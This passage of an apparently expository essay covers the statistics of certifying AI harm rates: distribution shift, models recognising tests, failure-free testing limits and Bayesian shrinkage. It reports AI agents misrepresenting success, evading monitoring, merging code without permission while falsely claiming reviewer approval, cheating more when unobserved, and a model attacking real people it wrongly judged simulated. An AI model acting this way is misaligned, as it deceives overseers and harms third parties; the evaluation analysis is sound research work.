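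Many agents save files and notes as they work, and a server an agent has set up remains when the next step fails. For these agents, the limit of 10 is probably more accurate than 169. Tasks with a few checkpoints fall in between. A designation that covers a multi-step harm should therefore state how many attempts it allows for and what work survives a failure.

Both limits also depend on the untested assumption that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who reported that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

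The assumption could be badly wrong if a cause affects every step at once. Suppose the agent has a tool that makes every step easy in 8.8% of campaigns, and always fails in the rest. If the evaluators set up each try from scratch, they would see the same pattern of results. But the agent would complete the task in four attempts 8.8% of the time, instead of one time in 16,600.

### Tests that differ from real use

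Suppose the law firm's assistant leaks a record whenever an employee writes in French, and never otherwise. The vendor tests it on 10,000 conversations from a collection in which one in a million is in French, and finds no leaks. The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the leak rate is correct for conversations from that collection. But if 30% of the firm's own conversations are in French, the assistant's leak rate there is 30%.

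Kaur argues in general terms that a clean record on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the harm rate for another, unless the tester adds an assumption that links them. This is because the harm may be confined to inputs that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all of the inputs in use.

The simplest way to justify such an assumption is to draw the test conversations at random from the firm's real ones. A weaker assumption is that no kind of conversation is more than, say, five times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in real use can then be at most five times the rate in the test, so 10,000 clean trials support a bound of 15 in 10,000. If the test leaves out some kinds of conversation, the vendor has to add their share of real use to the bound. A test that omits kinds making up 1% of real conversations cannot support a limit below 1%, however long it runs.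 To support the firm's limit of 3 in 10,000, the vendor would have to show that the test covers all but a tiny fraction of what employees do.

Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to see how far the tests are from actual use. Kaur measured similarity by shared words and by a neural network's representation of meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not cover real use.

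The comparison shows that these benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, which is unsurprising because they were written to imitate attackers. Kaur points out that the prompts could still be close to what real attackers send, and that there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar risk, because two requests can differ only in the word that makes one of them dangerous.

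A model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still cause harm in everyday use, because some harms need no attacker. A vendor who argues that a model which withstands attacks will also handle ordinary requests safely, since attacks are harder, is making another linking assumption. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In around 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around 2% an agent evaded monitoring. Some agents merged code without permission and falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it.

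Counting failures in real sessions measures the system in actual use, so evaluators don't have to show that a test predicts its behavior there. They still have to show that the results apply to other users and later versions. The drawback is that any harm has already happened by the time somebody counts it.

### Models that recognise the test

A test can match real use in every way its designers thought of and still be unrepresentative if the model can tell that it is a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Answers had also leaked onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. A trial in which the model has found the answers is weak evidence of how it would do on a new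 question.

AI systems now commonly recognize safety tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings.

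A model that suspects it is being tested may not be sure, and may not act on the suspicion. But suppose that a model causes harm only when it has no such suspicion. If suspicion arose at random in 96% of trials, the other 4% would still count. Ten thousand clean tests would then count as only 400, with an upper bound of 0.75%, and the developer could compensate by running 25 times as many. But suspicion probably depends on what the test looks like, and if the model recognises every test of a certain kind, more tests of that kind provide no further evidence.

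A hypothetical assessor starts out thinking there is a 75% chance that a model is safe, a 20% chance that it is openly unsafe, with a harm rate of 1 in 100, and a 5% chance that it recognises every test and is unsafe only when it does not suspect one. After 300 clean results, the chance that the model is openly unsafe has fallen to about 1%, and the assessor is 93% sure that it is safe. After 3,000, the assessor has practically ruled out an openly unsafe model but is still only 94% sure. The chance of hidden danger has risen from 5% to 6%, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same clean results. If the designation requires 95% confidence, no number of further tests of the same kind will be enough.

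Using different tests may not help if the model responds to all of them in the same way. Kaur notes that when a model uses a single strategy for anything it takes to be a test, that strategy limits how much the tester can learn from all the tests together.

How serious test awareness is depends on whether it changes what the model does. cheema distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model that is fully aware and fully invariant would cause no problem. Awareness seemed to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The 43% may be lower than AISI's figure because the measure is narrower. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

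The most reassuring evidence comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. If that held generally, test results would overstate the danger, and a clean record would be worth more than it seems. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested.

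That finding may also explain a less comforting result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line tells the model that it is being tested and also hints at what the test measures, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

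The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one obviously artificial environment and the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good record in obvious traps does not extend to realistic work.

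If developers could measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested, they could correct for it as they would for any other difference between tests and use. Cheating was about five times as common without the line. If the same factor applied to leaks, an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 from tests that the model recognised would become about 15 in 10,000 in use. But nobody can measure the factor for a harm that never occurs in testing, and the factor for cheating may be a poor substitute.

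When a model thinks a test is simulated, failures keep more of their value as evidence than clean results do. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who dismisses such failures because the model thought nothing was real relies on the model's judgement, which was wrong in July.

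XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The two explanations have very different implications for a safety designation, and running the same simulations again would not settle which is right.

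The usual response is to make tests more realistic. This can expose a model that behaves well only when it notices signs of a test, but not one that behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use, because even a perfect imitation leaves some doubt. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose instead making real use look more like a test, so that a model that can never be certain has a reason to behave well everywhere. The idea is untried, and it would leave any hidden aims of the model unchanged. But the law firm could apply a modest version by planting fake confidential files among the real ones. As long as the assistant could not tell them apart, each conversation that touched a fake file would test it under the conditions of real use, and leaking that file would not harm the firm.

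## Prior belief and the limits of failure-free testing

Some safety limits are too strict for anyone to verify by testing, even if every test is realistic, every trial is independent, and the system behaves in tests exactly as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic argument for this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their best-known example was the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

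### What failure-free hours predict

For a system that runs continuously, a failure rate per hour, λ, is easier to work with. If λ is constant, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*). Because λ is unknown, Littlewood and Strigini describe the assessor's belief about it with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*. The curve's height at each value of λ is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ), and the distribution's mean is *a*/*b*.

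Now suppose the system runs for *t₀* hours without failing. Bayes' theorem multiplies the curve by the chance of that record at each possible rate, which is e^(−λ*t₀*). The result is another gamma distribution, with *b* + *t₀* in place of *b*. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over the new curve gives:

chance of *t* more failure-free hours = ((*b* + *t₀*) / (*b* + *t₀* + *t*))^*a*

The test hours appear in the formula only as an addition to *b*, so *b* is in effect the number of failure-free hours the assessor credits to the system before the test begins.

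To represent an assessor with no prior information, Littlewood and Strigini treat all failure rates as equally plausible by setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. The formula then simplifies to *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The assessor has to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years of running one copy, for the median time to failure to be a billion hours.

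The same reasoning applies to the law firm's assistant. If it leaks nothing in 10,000 test conversations, an assessor with no other information should give only even odds that it will leak nothing in the next 10,000, which is one day's use.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic to treat all rates as equally plausible. Statisticians have other ways of representing ignorance, but they make little difference here. Setting *a* to ½ instead of 1 cuts the requirement from a billion failure-free hours to a third of a billion. Classical statistics doesn't reduce the requirement either, because its rule of three gives the same bound as the curve for an ignorant assessor, which puts 95% of the probability below a rate of 3/*t₀*.

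### What a strong prior contributes

An assessor who can't test for long enough has to start with a favourable belief about the system. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the tester has only 1,000 hours. The table shows the chance of a million failure-free hours under several priors. The third and fourth rows use the values Littlewood and Strigini chose.

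| Prior | Before the test | After 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 100,000 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 332,333 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| *a* = 0.11, *b* = 837 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1 | 25% | 50% |

In the third and fourth rows, the assessor starts with nearly even odds of a million failure-free hours and finishes with even odds, so the test adds at most four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after 1,000 hours of testing must have believed in it beforehand.

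The last row is a partial exception. This assessor expects the system either to fail early or to last a very long time, and gives it only a 50% chance of surviving the test. If it survives, the chance of a million hours without failure doubles. A short test therefore provides stronger evidence when bad systems tend to fail quickly. But even this assessor needed some reason to believe, before any testing, that the system had a one in four chance of running for more than a century.

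### Why debugging and backup copies don't close the gap

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA and examined several ways around it. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

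Testers usually find and fix some failures, so they could try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

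Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and the tester needs another long run without failures to be confident that it has not.

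Engineers often protect against hardware faults by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, so the software equivalent is to have separate teams write different versions. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

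Experiments give little support to the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testers also cannot easily check for joint failures in a system meant to be extremely reliable. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test will probably find none.

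### What could justify a strong prior

A developer who argues that a program deserves trust because a good process produced it may need a long record of success from that process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give a 92% chance, and a 99% chance requires 98. A success here is a finished product that proved extremely reliable, which itself takes years of use to establish. The record of similar products is also hard to use as evidence, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

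Simple design helps because a small program has fewer places for mistakes and people can understand all of it, but a program can only be as simple as its task allows. Someone who claims that a program is simple enough to have no faults also needs a record of how often programs of that kind turn out to have none, which is the same sort of evidence that the argument from process requires.

A mathematical proof covers every input at once, but Littlewood and Strigini had two objections to relying on one. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. More fundamentally, a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. They expected better tools to reduce the danger of mistakes but not of a mismatch. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they added that the tools had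 improved, but nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. An assessor needs that frequency to convert a proof into a prior.

Combining these kinds of evidence has limited benefit. A good process supports a somewhat better prior, and a long run without failures improves on it, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the combination to justify a failure rate close to one in a billion hours. They gave no fixed number at which testing stops being useful, though others have often cited them for one. How low a failure rate an assessor can justify depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

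### Committing to one or two beliefs

A practical drawback of the gamma distribution is that choosing *a* and *b* commits the assessor to a probability for every possible failure rate, although the evidence may support only one or two of those probabilities. The choice of curve would hardly matter if there were many failures, but it can decide the answer when there are none.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

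*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars and compares it with a classical calculation from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. The fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to estimate its death rate to within 20% if that rate were the same as for human drivers.

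Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than the limit, and that the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts all the probability on two rates:

- 90% on a car that only just meets the goal, because a safer car would be even more likely to have a clean record.
- 10% on a car that is barely over the limit, because such a car is the hardest of the unacceptable ones to expose.

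Write *θ* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the goal and *p* for the limit. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the car is within the limit are:

(*θ* / (1 − *θ*)) × ((1 − *ε*) / (1 − *p*))ⁿ

Ninety-five per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Since both rates are tiny, solving for *n* gives approximately:

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

With 90% prior confidence, *n* is 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. The formula also shows how much *n* depends on the prior.

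| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A conservative assessor with 50% prior confidence needs almost exactly as many test miles as the classical method requires. An assessor with 95% needs no road test, because the prior already meets the standard. A developer could avoid 200 million miles of testing by persuading the assessor to raise the prior from 50% to 90%, so a regulator who accepts this method has to examine that prior as carefully as the driving record.

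Two features of the method limit that temptation. First, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the design goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. Second, a single failure greatly increases the mileage required. With a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the car needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths. If there is one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion. The increase is so large because the worst case is now that a car which meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

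Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer version of the work, that no single prior is the most cautious for every question. A car barely over the limit is the worst case when an assessor asks whether it is within the limit. The same assumption is optimistic when the assessor asks how many people the car will kill, because a car far over the limit would kill more.

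They also say the 90% could come from the past record of similar safety systems. A self-driving car usually has a separate safety system that can stop the car, and this system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor could start from the fraction of comparable, similarly verified systems that proved free of dangerous faults in long use, then lower it somewhat for doubts about the data. Engineers cannot trace the design of the machine-learning parts back to its requirements in the same way, so evidence for a strong prior is much harder to find for those parts.

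The calculation still assumes that miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this too, and found that ignoring the doubt can make the result extremely optimistic. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system meets its goal but sees a 5% chance that it exceeds the limit and fails in one long cluster that almost any test would miss. Confidence in the system then cannot rise above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, however many failure-free trials follow.

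### Whether software has a failure rate

All these methods assume that a program has a failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that most programs do not have one, at least in the sense the formulas need. A program does not wear out the way metal parts corrode and crack. If it fails in certain circumstances, it will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Two of their examples show how a failure-free record can mislead.

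A program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter can't go above 65,535. After 65,535 successful runs, the next run is certain to fail, even though the rule of three would put the program's failure rate below about 1 in 22,000.

Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run for two hours, although statistically it counts the same as running one copy for a million hours.

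Butler and Finelli had answered the general objection three decades earlier. They agreed that a program is either right or wrong for any given input, but its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody can predict exactly when it will receive one that it handles wrongly. Failures therefore appear random to the user, and the harm rate measures how often those inputs occur.

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replied to both examples. A tester has to define a trial, and every trial must start from the same state. In the counter example, each run changes the counter, which affects later runs, so the runs are not independent trials and the formula does not apply. If the program resets its counter before each run, the failure does not occur. In the other example, the date is an input and the test contained no leap day, and no statistical model supports confidence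 about an input that the tester has never tried.

The reply defends the mathematics, but testers still have to know which inputs matter and what state the program retains, which can be hard. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals and had even tried to avoid such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Few developers could show that, although a weaker assumption about the inputs still supports a weaker bound.

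Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful development, better requirements and formal methods, which use mathematics to check a program against its specification. They cite a blind trial on car software containing 48 planted errors. A formal tool found all 48 and one more, in 60–80% less time than human reviewers. But the reviewers also found all 48, so the trial is better evidence of speed than of safety. The tool also came from Tudor's own company.

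Their main evidence is the record of the aviation standard DO-178, which prescribes how to develop and check software but does not assign it a failure rate. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. This record is impressive, but they are still using an absence of such failures to predict that future software will be safe. The record also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. A safety designation for passengers would have to count those crashes.

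Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that people can't settle such disputes without probabilities, because the question is which development methods lead to fewer accidents. Strigini has also defended Kalra and Paddock's driving calculation. In a message that Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he wrote that their conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

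### What carries over to language models

The objection that software always does the same thing in the same circumstances is weaker for language models than for aircraft software. As Broadwater's repeated prompts showed, a language model can answer the same prompt harmlessly one time and harmfully another. It can therefore have a harm rate for a single prompt, as well as for a mixture of prompts.

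The counter example applies to only some uses of a model. A chatbot that begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones meets Ladkin's condition of a fresh start, but an agent that works for weeks and keeps its own notes does not. A mistake in the notes can affect everything that follows, and a long task may push the agent into a state that no short test reached. Ten thousand ten-minute tests are therefore not evidence about a task that lasts 70 days, even though the total running time is about the same.

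The leap-day problem is worse for language models. A flight-control program receives a limited set of measurements, while people can type anything into a chatbot, and their habits change. Some of them are looking for an input that makes it fail. Butler and Finelli defend randomness by assuming that the environment supplies bad inputs by chance, but an attacker who finds one will send it again. Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial because the important unknown is whether someone finds a working input.

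The cost of running copies limits testing less than it did in 1993, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about whether the tester could recognise a failure more important. The grader for a language model is often another model, and if it never detects a certain kind of leak, running more tests will not fix that.

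Even with cheap copies and a perfect grader, testing cannot feasibly show that the most serious harms are rare enough. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, and its owner wants to show with 95% confidence that it will cause a catastrophe at most once in ten years. By the rule of three, the owner would need 30 years of the service's entire traffic, or about 11 trillion conversations, without a catastrophe. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its cybersecurity incidents would equal about half a day of that traffic.

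A claim of that kind has to rest mostly on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini's objections then apply to whatever supports that prior. For example, Anthropic's case against severe misalignment of an unknown kind relies partly on experience with earlier models, which is a short record of the development process. Nobody has a proof that covers a whole language model, and no large model is simple. Retraining a model to fix one failure can change its behaviour elsewhere, so the developer can't assume that its failure-free record from before the retraining still applies.

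The argument for a strong prior works better for the ordinary software around a model. The law firm could install a small program that removes every file an employee may not see before the assistant receives anything. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods. If the firm is 90% confident that the program keeps the leak rate below 3 in a million, the conservative method requires about 2,500 clean conversations to support the limit of 3 in 10,000, while the classical method requires about 10,000. With 10% confidence, the conservative method requires about 17,300. That 90% confidence has to account for every way a leak could happen, including those the program cannot stop, such as somebody copying a confidential detail into a file open to all employees.

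## Using evidence from similar systems and earlier versions

An assessor who is 90% confident in a program before testing it usually bases that confidence on the record of other programs. AI developers similarly cite their earlier models as grounds for trusting a new one. Statisticians have methods for combining a system's own results with those of related systems, and for determining when the related systems' results should count for little.

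### Pulling small samples towards the average

Suppose a regulator ranks AI systems by the share of tests in which they caused harm. One system has no harms in ten tests and another has one harm in 10,000. The first ranks higher, with 0% against 0.01%, although its record rules out only harm rates above 26%, while the second's rules out rates above about 0.05%. Systems with few tests are overrepresented at the top of such a ranking, and also at the bottom, because one harm in ten tests gives a rate of 10%.

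Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each system's estimate towards the average of similar systems, more strongly when its own data are few. The best-known version is the James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. It applies to *k* measurements of different quantities, each with a normally distributed error of the same known variance, σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, *x*. James and Stein replace it with:

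estimate = *m* + *c*(*x* − *m*), where *c* = 1 − (*k* − 2)σ²/*S*

*m* is a value chosen in advance, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and *m*. If the measurements are much more spread out than their errors would explain, *c* is close to 1 and the estimates stay close to the measurements. If errors alone could explain the spread, *c* is close to 0 and every estimate is near *m*. Statisticians often use the average of the measurements as *m*, and then replace *k* − 2 with *k* − 3.

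With three or more quantities, or four or more if *m* is the average, this gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual estimate can get worse.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the method to predict how 18 baseball players would hit after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, based on their batting averages up to that point. They also used it to estimate rates of an infectious disease and the accuracy of a common statistical test. The method cut the squared error by more than half in all three cases.

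Applied directly to the batting averages, the formula gives a *c* of 0.21, so each estimate keeps about a fifth of the player's distance from the group average of .265. This reduces the total squared error by about 70%. Thurman Munson started at .178 and went on to hit .316, and the formula predicts .247. For Ellie Rodriguez, who started at .222 and went on to hit .226, the formula does worse than the raw average because it moves his estimate up to .256. According to notes on the data from Swarthmore College, the selection deliberately included Roberto Clemente as a presumed outlier. He started at .400 and went on to hit .346. The formula predicts .294, which is too low by almost as much as his raw average was too high.

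A safety regulator should care a great deal about outliers. A developer with 20 products may be content with a low total error, but the people using its most dangerous product need an accurate estimate for that product. Squared error also treats underestimates and overestimates of the same size as equally bad, and few regulators would agree.

### A worked example with harm rates

For counts of harms, the usual tool is the beta-binomial model. Suppose a developer's earlier models had an average harm rate of 2%, with a typical spread of 1.4 percentage points around it. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98 describes this, and using it as a prior has the same effect as having already seen 2 harms in 100 tests. If a new model then produces *k* harms in *n* tests, its estimated harm rate is:

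(2 + *k*) / (100 + *n*)

This is a weighted average. The model's own rate gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 100), and the 2% from earlier models gets the rest.

| Result of the new tests | Model's own rate | Weight of its own data | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harms in 50 | 0% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 0 harms in 5,000 | 0% | 98% | 0.04% |
| 5 harms in 50 | 10% | 33% | 4.7% |

Fifty clean tests lower the estimated harm rate only from 2% to 1.3%. Such a small drop is reasonable, because a model with a harm rate of 2% would cause no harm in 50 tests 36% of the time. It would almost never cause no harm in 5,000 tests, so after that many clean tests the record of earlier models has little effect on the estimate.

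If the permitted harm rate is 5%, the model with five harms in 50 tests would pass on its estimate of 4.7%, even though its observed rate of 10% is twice the limit. A regulator can guard against this by looking at the whole distribution of possible harm rates instead of its average. The same calculation leaves a 38% chance that the model's harm rate is above 5%, so a rule requiring 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit would exclude it.

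The regulator should also ask how surprising the result was. If the new model was like its predecessors, there was only a 1.6% chance of five or more harms in 50 tests. A result that improbable is a reason to doubt that the new model is like them, and if it isn't, its estimated harm rate shouldn't be pulled towards their 2%.

An evidence gate could require that a system's own data carry a set weight in the estimate. In this example, a weight of 50% takes 100 tests, 90% takes 900 and 95% takes 1,900. If the earlier models were more alike, the prior would be worth more tests, and the new model would need more of its own to reach the same weight. With a spread of 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.4, the prior would be worth about 2,200 tests, and a weight of 90% would take nearly 20,000.

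Under this weight rule, a stronger prior increases the testing required, whereas in conservative Bayesian inference it reduces it. The rule makes sense if the regulator wants a designation to depend mainly on evidence about the system it names. A limit on the harm rate is still needed, because 900 clean tests leave an estimate of 0.2%, far above the law firm's limit of 0.03%. The rule also requires a good measure of how much earlier models differed, and three or four models are too few to provide one.

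### The dispute over hospital ratings

The US government has used shrinkage in public safety ratings, and the results were controversial. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, ran a website, Hospital Compare, that reported the share of heart attack patients at each hospital who died within 30 days. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so their raw death rates were very unstable. Medicare's statistical model adjusted for how ill the patients were and then pulled each hospital's rate towards the national average. A hospital with few patients was therefore rated about average almost regardless of how many of them died.

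Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, objected that small hospitals are typically worse than average and the model underestimated this. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, also found that death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia were lower at hospitals that treated more patients.

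The objection is hard to test on any one hospital, so George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested the predictions for small hospitals as a group. They fitted a version of Medicare's model to two years of data and used it to predict deaths in the next six months. In that period, the 747 hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients treated 1,302 such patients, fewer than two each on average. The model predicted that 23.1% of these patients (about 301) would die, but 28.3% (about 369) did.

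George and colleagues also matched each of these patients with five similar ones at the busiest hospitals, where 19.8% died. The actual gap was 8.5 percentage points, but the model predicted a gap of 1.5. The model moved each hospital's predicted death rate towards an average. When they let that average depend on the hospital's number of patients, the predictions for the small hospitals rose to between 28.4% and 29.7%. They don't claim that low volume causes the deaths, but a patient can use the prediction to choose a hospital without knowing the cause.

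Medicare's approach is easier to defend as a way to compare each hospital's death rate with the rate expected nationally for patients like its own. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) discusses Medicare's mandate to make this comparison, according to George and colleagues. If the model moves a small hospital's estimate towards the average for small hospitals, it rates an excellent one lower because of its size. Slides from FCSM (2013), a US conference on federal statistics, describe such peer groups as controversial because they affect rankings and change what a rating means. The slides call for both a conceptual reason and evidence for the choice of group.

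For a safety designation, Silber and colleagues have the better argument, because people who rely on the designation want to know the risk. Their criticism may apply to AI systems too, since a system with few tests may be new, rushed or the work of a small company, and each of these could make it more dangerous than the average well-tested system. Pulling its estimated risk towards that average would hide the risk of releasing it early. A regulator could use the same check as George and colleagues by adding up the predicted harms of all the systems it approved on little evidence and comparing the total with the harm that occurred. A hundred such systems together may provide enough data to show that the predictions were wrong, even if each system alone provides too little.

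### Pooling results in AI evaluations

AI evaluators increasingly have to work with small samples, because a single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for analysing such tests with hierarchical models, which apply shrinkage at several levels at once. The models group answers by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain, and each estimate draws on the others at its level. For example, a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues say that this gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation, while the usual significance tests need 20 to 30.

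In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance halfway between the two domains, at about 66%. That is better than weighting each domain by its number of questions, but it still assumes that both domains matter equally. A customer who only writes code should expect 47%. The harm rate for a designation should likewise be calculated by weighting each kind of task by its share of the intended use.

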